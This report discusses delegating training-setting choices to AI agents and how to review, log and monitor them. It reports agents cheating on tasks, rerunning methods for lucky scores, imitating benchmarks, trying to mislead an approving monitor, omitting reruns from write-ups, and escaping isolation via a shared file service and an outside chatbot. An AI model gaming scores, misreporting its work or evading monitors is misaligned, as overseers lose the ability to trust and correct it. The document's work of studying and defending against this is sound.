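5. Does the score that the tool pursues reward a bad choice?

To judge the size of a setting's effect, a team should take the largest credible result from a similar model and data, or run its own trial. For example, a higher learning rate added 16 to 23 points to Llama 2's harmful-response rate. If nobody has tested a setting, the team should treat its effect as unknown rather than zero.

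An automatic test must run without anyone having to remember to start it, and it must be able to detect the smallest change that matters. Refusal tests can detect large changes. Other faults appear only when a model is in use. In July, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access.

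That case also shows why "use" has to include internal use. A team can easily return to an earlier checkpoint until staff give the model real work or train another model on its outputs.

Some choices make later faults harder to find even if they barely change the model's behaviour. Examples include letting a grader read the chain of thought and deleting early checkpoints. A bad choice of this kind can also make the team's answers to the other questions wrong, because those answers depend on the same tests and records.

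The score matters because a search actively looks for whatever raises it. Suppose that 5 per cent of candidate models have lost their refusals. If this doesn't affect the score, the winner has a 5 per cent chance of being one of them. If losing refusals raises the score enough, one of them will win whenever the search includes any. With 20 candidates, the chance of that is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent,

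and with 100 candidates it is over 99 per cent. A longer search then makes a bad outcome more likely.

### Three groups

The answers sort the settings into three groups.

- A person decides if a bad choice could weaken oversight, or if it could have a large effect that the tests would probably miss or that the team couldn't undo.
- A tool chooses within approved limits if the effect is large or unknown but the tests would probably catch a bad choice in time. Settings with a small effect also belong here if the score rewards a bad choice.
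- A tool chooses freely, and logs the value, if the effect is small and the score doesn't reward a bad choice.

Each team has to define "large" for itself, preferably as the smallest change it would want its safety test to detect. Settings whose effects multiply, such as the learning rate and an adapter's alpha, need a joint limit.

### An invented fine-tuning job

Suppose an insurance company adapts an open chat model with 8 billion parameters to answer customers' questions about claims. A research agent has three days to tune it. The agent fine-tunes the model on past conversations and some safety examples, then uses reinforcement learning with a grader that scores how well each response answers the question. Staff read samples of the model's chain of thought to check whether it is inventing policy terms.

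The placings in the table are judgements based on experiments with mostly small models, and another team could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Setting | Who decides | Reason | What would move it up a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score to raise, and safety tests | Person | The search optimises every other setting for this score | Already at the top |
| Starting model | Person | Safety results from one base model may not hold for another | Already at the top |
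| Data sources, and the author of any synthetic text | Person | Harmless-looking text can misalign a model in ways that general tests miss | Already at the top |
| Share of each approved source | Tool, within limits | Shares can matter a great deal, but a small trial can test them | The agent removes so much good data that a doubtful source exceeds its approved share |
| Learning rate, examples per step, epochs | Tool, within limits | They can strongly affect refusals, which are easy to test | The harmful-response rate keeps rising as the task loss falls |
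| Shape of the learning-rate schedule | Tool, freely | It made little difference between models with equal loss | The schedule would exceed the limit on the peak rate or on the sum of the rates |
| Which weights may change | Person | A switch can defeat a protection that passed its test | Already at the top |
| Adapter rank and alpha | Tool, within limits | They affect the size of the change to the model | The agent wants to exceed the last tested value of learning rate × α/r |
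| Examples per processor | Tool, freely | They affect only speed if the examples per step stay the same | The examples per step change |
| Reward, including any length penalty, and what the grader reads | Person | A bad choice can teach cheating or hide it from the staff who read the reasoning | Already at the top |
| Reference model, and tokens that the KL penalty covers | Person | The penalty can make the reasoning less faithful | Already at the top |
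| Beta, with the penalty on final answers only | Tool, within limits | It can make the model safer or less safe, and tasks with known loopholes can show which | The agent rescales the reward, or silent cheating becomes more common |
| Answers per question | Tool, within limits | Its effect on alignment is unknown | A trial finds an effect that the usual tests would miss |
| How often the run saves a checkpoint | Tool, within limits | With too few, the team can't rewind to before a fault | The agent wants to delete checkpoints before the final safety test |
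| Seed | Tool, freely | Nobody can know in advance which seed is better | The agent trains with several seeds and keeps the best model |
| Checkpoint to release | Person | This is the last choice before customers use the model | Already at the top |

A person makes seven of these decisions, six of them before training starts. Seven is few enough for someone to read each proposal properly.

A setting can move out of the top group if limits rule out its dangerous values. Saving too few checkpoints would weaken oversight, but the agent can't save too few once a person has set a minimum. Beta is in the middle group only because a person has already excluded the reasoning from the KL penalty.

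Software outside the agent's control should watch for the events in the last column, because an agent trying to raise a score has a reason to overlook them. Settings can also be moved to a level that requires less approval. For example, if several trials find that the number of answers per question has no effect on safety, the agent can choose that number freely.

### A small experiment and a frontier release

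The same setting can belong in different groups depending on what will happen to the model. The table compares the insurance model with a small internal experiment and a frontier model (one of the most capable available) that is about to be released.

| Setting | Small experiment | Insurance model | Frontier release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Tool, from an approved pool | Person | Person |
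| Learning rate | Tool, freely | Tool, within limits | Person, after a search on smaller models |
| What the grader reads | Tool, within limits | Person | Person, with a software check of every environment |
| Seed | Tool, freely | Tool, freely | Tool, within a fixed number of attempts |
| Checkpoint to keep | Tool, freely | Person | Person, after outside tests |

In the small experiment, an agent trains a few billion-weight models in an isolated environment to compare two versions of the loss. Nobody uses the models and the team deletes them afterwards, so almost every choice is reversible. A person still needs to approve the purpose, the budget and what may leave the environment. If the team wants to train another model on the outputs, it should treat them as a new data source, since a model trained on another model's text can pick up its traits. If the team copies the winning settings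 into a product, it needs to ask the five questions again.

A frontier developer has far less room for error. It can't recall weights that it has published, and even on its own servers OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o. Small effects also matter more. If users send a million harmful requests a day, a rise of 0.1 points in the harmful-response rate means another 1,000 harmful answers a day. With a spread between seeds of 3 points, the earlier formula for detecting a difference that small gives

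2 × (2.8 × 3 / 0.1)² ≈ 14,100 training runs for each setting.

No developer can run that test, and a person can't see such a small effect either. The sensible policy is therefore to keep values from an earlier model that has proved safe in use unless there is a good reason to change them. The agent can search for settings on smaller models, and a person can then approve the complete list for the final run.

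OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a pre-deployment estimate of the probability and severity of harm from several sources, including loss of control over the model. The estimate applies to a particular model, so if an agent later changes the data or runs another few hundred training steps, the developer should repeat at least the tests that the change could affect. Chan and colleagues also suggest surveying how AI was involved each time a company makes a high-stakes decision about a training run or deployment. This would show whether people are still making the decisions that the list assigns to them.

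### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulation has a well-developed version of the middle group. In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can approve specified changes to an AI model before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to include, and the FDA issued a new edition in August 2025 with the same three parts:

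- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, and whether software will make it automatically.
- The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and deliver the update. It sets the pass mark in advance and gives a reason for any planned change to the model's architecture or training hyperparameters.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

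If a modified model misses its pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and abandon the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A manufacturer that departs from the plan may be breaking the law, and the FDA can seize the product.

One hypothetical example in the guidance is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining on more data to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original's. A retrained version that gives fewer false alarms and stays within that margin needs no new application.

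In a second scenario, the retrained model is no better or worse on either measure, but it can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this unexpected improvement, the manufacturer must apply for approval again, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

The insurance company could write a similar plan for the learning rate. The agent may choose any value up to the one that the model's developer recommends, provided that the harmful-response rate rises by no more than 3 points. The company should require the whole 95 per cent interval to stay below that margin. Suppose that the new model seems 0.5 points worse. With 16 seeds for each version and the same spread as before, the upper end of the interval is

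0.5 + 1.96 × 1.1 = 2.7 points,

so the model passes. With three seeds the upper end is 5.2 points, and it fails. A rule that required only "no significant difference" would pass both, so the agent could get a new value approved more easily by testing it less.

The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the latest version. Without the comparison to the original, five updates that each added 3 points to the harmful-response rate could raise it by 15 points without breaking the rule.

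The approach has limits for language models. The FDA is independent of the manufacturer, whereas a company's own approver may report to the person who wants the release. A monitor has one job and a few agreed measures, while a language model can go wrong on subjects that nobody listed. Advance approval is therefore much better suited to the learning rate, whose main known danger is easy to test, than to a new data source.

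### The argument for more human control

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give the most careful argument against handing over too much to agents. They consider using agents for alignment research, which includes testing how training choices affect safety, and they assume that the agents are not deliberately sabotaging anything.

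They begin by stating that the research must estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate must be accurate as well as reassuring.

The next premise is that assessing whether a powerful model is safe takes judgements that have no clear criteria and that people systematically get wrong. Developers can't release the model just to see whether it does harm, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. Somebody has to judge what the results imply about real use and combine pieces of evidence that may share a flaw.

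A shared flaw can make passing several tests much weaker evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model passes each of ten tests half the time. If the tests are independent, a model that passes them all has about a 0.01 per cent chance of being misaligned. If all ten depend on the same faulty judge and always give the same result, the chance is about 5 per cent, nearly 500 times as high.

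Bowkis and colleagues then argue that agents' errors will be harder to spot than people's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes. Agents also produce more work than people can read, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for anyone to follow.

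The final premise is that trial and error won't fix this. In most sciences a wrong result eventually fails in practice, but here the failure could be the release of a dangerous model. Agents would have to make these judgements reliably the first time, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that no known training method can ensure that.

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that much of the work resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating, but he expects conceptual work to be harder to check. Comparing two learning rates is clearly experimental, while deciding whether the tests cover everything that could go wrong is closer to conceptual work. This is one reason to have a person choose the tests.

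The claim that agents' errors are harder to spot is still mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, but its developer caught and counted those attempts. The final premise applies much more to a frontier release than to a small model that its developer can withdraw.

This argument is also difficult to use in support of human approval, because asking reviewers to approve an agent's conclusions won't help if they can't see its errors. Bowkis and colleagues mainly call for better ways to train and check agents. The argument does support having people choose the target, the tests and the weight of each test before the agent produces any results, because these choices don't depend on finding a mistake in the agent's work.

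### The argument for less human control

People make serious mistakes with training settings too. Anthropic accidentally left out a fine-tuning dataset, and graders at three companies had access to reasoning that should have been hidden from them. Requiring a person's approval would probably not have prevented these mistakes, because the people in charge already intended the right thing and the software did something else. The remedy is an automatic check that the run matches the approved plan, though a person must still decide what the plan should be.

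A more damaging objection is that reviewers get tired and approve by habit. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) studied over a million changes to financial firms' technology for *Implementing technology change*. Many firms had boards that reviewed major changes. These boards approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes the FCA examined from 2019, and some had rejected none, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Major changes were still twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident.

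High approval rates can also mean that teams withdraw bad proposals before the board sees them. But in *Streamlining change approval*, the research programme DORA found no evidence that more formal review by outsiders was associated with fewer failed software changes.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used to require users to approve individual commands, and they approved 97 per cent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one of each tester's approval requests with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed,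 so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the testers were not protecting their own work and Anthropic was making the case for its new default. It is a strong argument against asking a person to approve every value an agent tries, but a weaker one against asking about a few important choices, because the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. A plan may simply be easier to disagree with than a command, but people were evidently reading some of the plans. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

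A company can also check whether its approvers understand what they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and question the people responsible, who may not use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause every release that depends on it. If a quarter of all such work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

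Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to be more careful when they know they might be audited. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. The audits would take skilled staff away from other work, so they make the most sense for the settings in the top group.

The remaining objection to human approval is that agents sometimes choose better than people. Anthropic's agents did far better than two of its researchers on one research problem, and Pioneer Agent chose the number of epochs to suit each task. A person who insisted on default settings could also release a less safe model. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama 2 gave harmful answers far more often with the defaults than with the best settings researchers found.

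But these results show only that agents and searches are good at raising the score they are given, and some of Anthropic's agents raised theirs by cheating. A team can include refusals in the score and let the agent search for a learning rate. But if the agent chose the reward or the safety tests, it would be choosing the standard by which the team judges its work, and a higher score would no longer be evidence that it had chosen well.

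## Reviewing and logging the delegated choices

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026) tested whether agents could repair ten alignment failures in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents chose almost everything except the tests, which people chose. This included the training method, data and settings for 1,601 attempted repairs. Nobody could have checked that many by hand, so the researchers built a review process around the agents, and much of it would suit an ordinary training team.

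### How well the agents did

Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model of 2 to 7 billion weights for about 30 minutes on one processor, got a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results and a survey of published methods, but they could not train on the outputs of a stronger model.

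Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator calculated

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

and the overall score was the geometric mean of these values. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 53 per cent.

The best methods closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods did well in almost every comparison on Petri, an automated audit that generates conversations to provoke bad behaviour. Petri is the cleaner test, because Chen and colleagues had used the unseen benchmark to decide which methods to audit. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7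 times larger. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The claim that the repairs preserved general ability is weaker. The evaluator rejected a method only if the 95 per cent interval for its score on a test of ability lay entirely below the original model's interval. With the number of questions used, a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The reward-hacking repair lowered the score on school mathematics by 10 points. A rule that requires only "no significant difference" in refusals has the same weakness.

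Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people, collecting 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents had roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the comparison mostly shows how much repeated attempts can achieve at low cost.

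Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help either, since thirty runs with one did about as well as thirty without. This suggests that a person doesn't need to set the starting direction. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because the agents could drop the idea after a fair try and both groups read the same survey of earlier research.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. However, the checkpoint had already had some alignment training, and Petri supplied both the score that the agent was trying to raise and the final result. The researchers did not test whether any of the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other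 tasks.

### Five safeguards in order

Chen and colleagues put each proposed method through the same sequence.

1. Before training, the agent writes a short description of the method, with its reasons, loss, data and training settings. The system freezes this text before any result exists and later posts it unchanged beside the score, so the agent can't adjust its explanation to fit the outcome.
2. One monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or text from the agent or a larger model. Another compares the code with the description. It rejects the method if the two differ in substance, or if the description omits something that a reader would need to repeat the run, such as a hyperparameter.
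3. Approval covers only that exact code. If the agent edits it, the agent needs a new approval, and the evaluator won't score a method without one.
4. A separate evaluator loads the trained weights, runs the tests and returns only summary scores.
5. The data for the hidden test sits under another user account, which the agents' account has no permission to read.

The last three don't depend on the agent's cooperation, because the operating system blocks disallowed requests. In PostTrainBench, by contrast, an agent had a working access key and only a written instruction not to misuse it.

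The second safeguard is the most relevant to settings, because an agent can't omit a setting and still get a score. But a monitor has to judge which details matter. One published sample description gives the adapter's rank and alpha, the number of epochs, the batch size, the learning rate and beta, but not the seed, the learning-rate schedule or the dataset version. The researchers shortened it for publication, so the original may have been fuller. A fixed list of required items would still be more dependable, and software can check that every item is present.

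### Cheating that the safeguards did not stop

After the runs, another monitor read every transcript, including the chains of thought, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 (2.4 per cent), and Chen and colleagues excluded those results. The true figure may be higher, since the reviewer was the same model as the agents and may have the same blind spots.

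In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the monitor that approves proposals. Some did more than one of these, so the numbers add up to more than 39.

Only the reruns ever succeeded, and one reached the top three on its leaderboard. The five safeguards are poorly suited to stopping them. A rerun's score can be misleading even when its description is honest, its code matches that description, its approval is valid and its evaluation is fair. A reviewer can spot the problem only by seeing how many times the agent tried, so a log that keeps only the winning run is not enough.

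### What to record

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a four-layer record for research by agents: the hypotheses and reasoning, the code with every parameter, the versions of the data, and the exact path the agent took. A training team needs all four, plus the safety results and the names of the people who approved the important choices.

The table shows one entry for the insurance company's claims assistant, after the agent has finished its search. All the details are invented. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, and changing a single character of the file changes the code.

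| Item | Entry | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs covered | Runs 39 to 54, reinforcement learning; last approved run: 24 | Fixes what to compare with |
| Changed settings | Beta 0.02 → 0.01; answers per question 8 → 16; reward scale unchanged | Puts the two changes at the top of a list of 52 settings |
| Who or what chose each setting | Agent, within limits: the two changes and 11 others. Head of model risk: reward, reference model and 6 others. Library defaults: 31 | Exposes the values that nobody considered |
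| Reasons | Agent: "Reward stopped rising after step 120 in trial 27" | Gives a claim to check against trial 27 |
| Data | 12,400 customer questions, version 6, fingerprint 9f2c…e71a | Reveals any later edit |
| Code | Version 4b7d1e2, with a list of library versions | Makes a repeat possible, and catches changed defaults |
| Seeds | 101 to 116; the team named 101 for release before training | Shows that nobody picked the luckiest model |
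| Grader inputs | Question and final answer only; swapping the reasoning changed none of 500 scores | Confirms that the reward ignores the reasoning |
| All trials | 14 in the search (25 to 38): 1 chosen, 9 scored lower, 3 crashed, 1 halted for silent cheating | Shows how much luck the winning score may contain |
| Safety results | Harmful responses 10.1%, against 9.8% before; 95% interval for the change −1.8 to +2.4 points, limit +3. Cheating on 6 of 200 loophole tasks in both versions, 1 of them silently | Lets the reviewer apply the limits |
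| Approvals | Plan: head of model risk, 9 March. Checkpoint: the same person, 13 March, after reading 60 answers | Names somebody who can explain the decision |
| Previous entry | Fingerprint 77ab…03d5 | Makes later tampering visible |

The line on library defaults is easy to leave out because training software usually saves only the values that the engineer typed in. A reviewer needs every value the program used, including any beta set by default.

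The halted trial, one of 14, produced silent cheating, and the winning settings came from the same search. A reviewer should also check how close beta in that trial was to the value the agent finally chose. This check is possible only because the team kept the failed trials.

A full record of the settings is only a few dozen numbers and takes up almost no space. Checkpoints and transcripts are much larger. A team that can't keep them all should at least keep those from the approved run, every halted trial and a random sample of the rest. Software should draw the sample, because an agent or engineer who chose what to delete could hide results from reviewers.

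### Why the agent must not be able to edit the record

An agent trying to raise a score has a reason to hide failed attempts. In InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its repeated reruns in its write-up. An agent may also accidentally damage a record, for example by deleting old files to make room for a checkpoint.

The training program should therefore write the facts into the record, and the agent should supply only its reasons, marked as its own statement. *Symposium* (2026), a framework for small research groups that use agents, similarly keeps the group's permanent history separate from the agents and other systems that work on it.

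Chaining the entries together makes any later change visible. Each entry's fingerprint covers the previous fingerprint as well as the entry's own text:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1),

where H is the function that computes fingerprints. If somebody changes entry 12 in a chain of 40, the stored fingerprints stop matching from that point on. An agent with permission to rewrite the whole file could recompute all of them, so the team should regularly copy the newest fingerprint to a place that the agent can't reach, such as an auditor's own computer. The chain can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. It shows only that nobody has changed it since.

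If several agents can read and write to the same log, they could also use it to pass messages to each other. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got round their isolation partly by writing files to an internal service for software packages, which they used as a message board. But sharing also has benefits. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading each other's results on sycophancy, the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, though they ran each version only once. A reasonable compromise is to let agents read selected results from a copy of the log, while only the training program can add to the original.

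### A ledger of 1.92 million numbers

A much larger experiment gives some idea of what a record can and can't do. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues reported it in a preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Maier (2026) describes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies, mostly about training or examining open language models, and reviewed each other's work. A shared ledger recorded which saved file each of the studies' 1.92 million figures came from. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

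A training team could copy this method by linking each harmful-response rate in a run record to the file of answers and labels that a program used to compute it. A reviewer could then recompute the rate in seconds or give the same answers to a different judge.

But a number can match its file and still be wrong. In one submission to a journal that the agents ran, a script had overwritten failed attempts with the correct answer. The ledger would have linked the resulting score to a real file that contained it. An agent acting as editor found the fault by reading the code, and found similar faults in two other submissions, all within 15 minutes.

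Reviewers who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The agent editor complained that such reviewers "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". A guest editor then turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. Of these, 77 of the 156 that reviewers had called major overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A team that uses a language model to review its training proposals should therefore let it run the code, and should test minor objections as well as major ones.

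The agents also interpreted their results poorly. In 68 per cent of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was none. The same mistake in a run record would turn "we found no significant change in refusals" into "refusals did not change", so the record should always give the confidence interval. In another case, the agents mistook thousands of errors from an overloaded service for a scientific finding. Logging failed requests separately from refusals would prevent a similar mistake in a safety test, where an empty answer could easily be counted as safe.

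### Review before a run

A reviewer should see the plan before the agent spends any money. The plan should list the settings a person must choose, the limits on the others, the safety tests with their pass marks, and the maximum number of trials. Once the reviewer approves it, software should store fingerprints of the plan, the code and the data, and block any run that doesn't match them. This applies the third of Anthropic's safeguards to a whole search instead of a single method.

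In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues for a stricter requirement, that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as the ones used in aviation.

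OpenAI set out its wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. The system has three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next. The summary below follows a detailed Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
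| Internal use | Staff, for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External use | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

A model in internal use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. One test replays records of real programming work to see how the new model behaves. These tests assess a finished model, so they would reveal a bad setting only if its effects appeared in the results. A model whose training had hidden its reasoning might pass, so someone also needs to review the settings themselves.

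### Review during a run

The person who approved the plan can't watch every step, so software has to detect changes that matter. The responses below are suggestions, and a team that trains only small experimental models could relax several of them.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The code, data or settings stop matching the approved plan | Stop automatically |
| A score changes when only the reasoning has changed | Stop automatically |
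| The record stops receiving entries, or the agent tries to alter it | Stop automatically |
| The agent reaches the internet or another system without permission | Stop automatically and keep every checkpoint |
| The harmful-response rate passes its limit | Test again with new requests, and pause if it fails again |
| Silent cheating on loophole tasks becomes more common | Pause until a person has read the transcripts |
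| The agent asks for a value outside its limits | Keep the old value while a person decides |
| A trial crashes or gets a low task score | Log it and continue |

The second test for harmful responses is there to limit false alarms. Suppose that a safe checkpoint has a 5 per cent chance of failing through bad luck with the requests. A run that tests 40 checkpoints would then stop needlessly with a probability of

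1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87 per cent.

If the run pauses only after two independent failures in a row, the probability of a false alarm falls to about 10 per cent. Without this rule, staff would get used to dismissing the alarm, much as Claude Code's users got used to approving commands.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for detecting dangerous behaviour during training. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored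 models.

According to 日本時事新聞, on 20 September an agent in a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured part of the network. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent barriers.

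OpenAI's later *Control Room* describes a central switch connected to every research job in which a model produces output. The switch halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works in the shared system that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program. If the switch fails, model output also stops.

This is a good design, but 35 seconds is less than 0.5 per cent of two and a half hours. Most of the delay in September came between the first human check and the stop. Automatic stopping shortens that period, unlike a faster switch, and OpenAI now stops a job without waiting for a person when it detects that a model has reached the internet. A smaller team should also decide in advance which events stop a run automatically, because people deciding during an incident will want to be sure before stopping the run.

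A switch that cuts off model output would presumably not stop ordinary fine-tuning on fixed examples, since the model generates no output during that kind of training. A team that relies on such a switch needs a second switch that stops the training program.

### Review after a run

After the run, a reviewer should compare the record with the approved plan, starting with the list of trials. A large number of nearly identical trials suggests that the agent kept repeating them until one scored well by chance. The reviewer should then retrain the model with the winning settings and new seeds, as after any search, and recompute the main safety results from the stored answers. The reviewer should also open a few discarded trials at random, because a trial that the agent labelled as crashed may have finished with an unfavorable result.

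The reviewer should not be the agent that ran the search, and preferably not another copy of the same model. In the 936-agent experiment, many agents ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots. If a team has only one model, a program that checks numbers against files will be more independent than a second copy's opinion.

Review has to continue after people start using the model. Before a public release, OpenAI reviews past alerts from internal use and has outside testers examine its most capable models. According to 日本時事新聞, it investigates every failure of a safeguard, whether or not it caused harm. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. For a training team, the most useful part of such an investigation is tracing the fault to a setting, which is possible only if the record still contains the values, the reasons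 for them and the earlier checkpoints.

### What the law asks developers to document

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of training choices. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the training methods, the key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the model is designed to optimise, the sources of the data, and how the provider selected and filtered it. For models that pose a systemic risk, the provider must also describe its evaluations, any adversarial testing, and adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning.

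The Act requires providers to give reasons for key design choices. It doesn't name specific settings, such as the learning rate or the KL penalty, or distinguish between choices made by people and by agents. If an agent chose the reward and logged only the value, the provider would have trouble explaining a key design choice. Companies therefore have a legal reason to record why an agent chose something, at least for the most important settings.

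The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, adds a form on which providers explain how and why they made their key design choices. A sample answer on the form mentions an optimiser and the number of epochs, but only to illustrate the expected level of detail. The code also requires a safety report for the riskiest models.

Most companies that fine-tune somebody else's model have much lighter duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The insurance company would use a tiny fraction of that, so it would keep a run record for its own benefit.

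California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models and requires the biggest of these companies to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Like the EU rules, the law has no provisions on particular training settings or specifically on settings that agents choose.

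However, SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable. If a developer wrote in its framework that a named person approves whatever a grader can read, breaking that promise could violate the law. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars in fines, and that the case might become the first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The risk of such accusations also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

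### What the companies' own frameworks cover

The companies' frameworks are mostly about what a model can do, and much less about how the companies trained it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent research group METR, finds that the frameworks commonly include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some form of internal and external oversight. It does not list approval of individual training settings as a common element.

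OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a typical example. If a model under development reaches the highest level of dangerous capability, called Critical, the company requires safeguards during development as well as before release. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. This makes clear who is responsible for the model as a whole, but a weakly supervised choice of data or reward might never reach the senior staff if the model's capabilities stayed below Critical.

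OpenAI's newer governance framework, which responds to the EU and Californian rules, covers the company's released models and some that it uses internally. For the internal models, the risk is that a model might evade human oversight. An agent that chooses settings for its successor could pose this risk, so such a framework would be a natural place for a company to state which training choices an agent may make alone.

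Developers' published guidelines for model behaviour can also apply when one model trains another. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 covers this case directly. When Claude helps to develop AI, Anthropic wants it to shape other models only as its instructions and the intentions of the people it works for allow. Claude should not steer them towards its own views about training or try to preserve its own traits, and it should keep both its work and the resulting models understandable to people. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec had a more general rule that models should not pursue goals of their own, such as self-preservation or gathering computing power, whatever the task.

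Such guidelines are worth having because an agent makes many small choices that no plan mentions, but the guidelines are weak evidence of what a particular agent did. The agents in Anthropic's August study were Claude models, and eight of their transcripts still contained attempts to mislead the monitor that approved their training methods.
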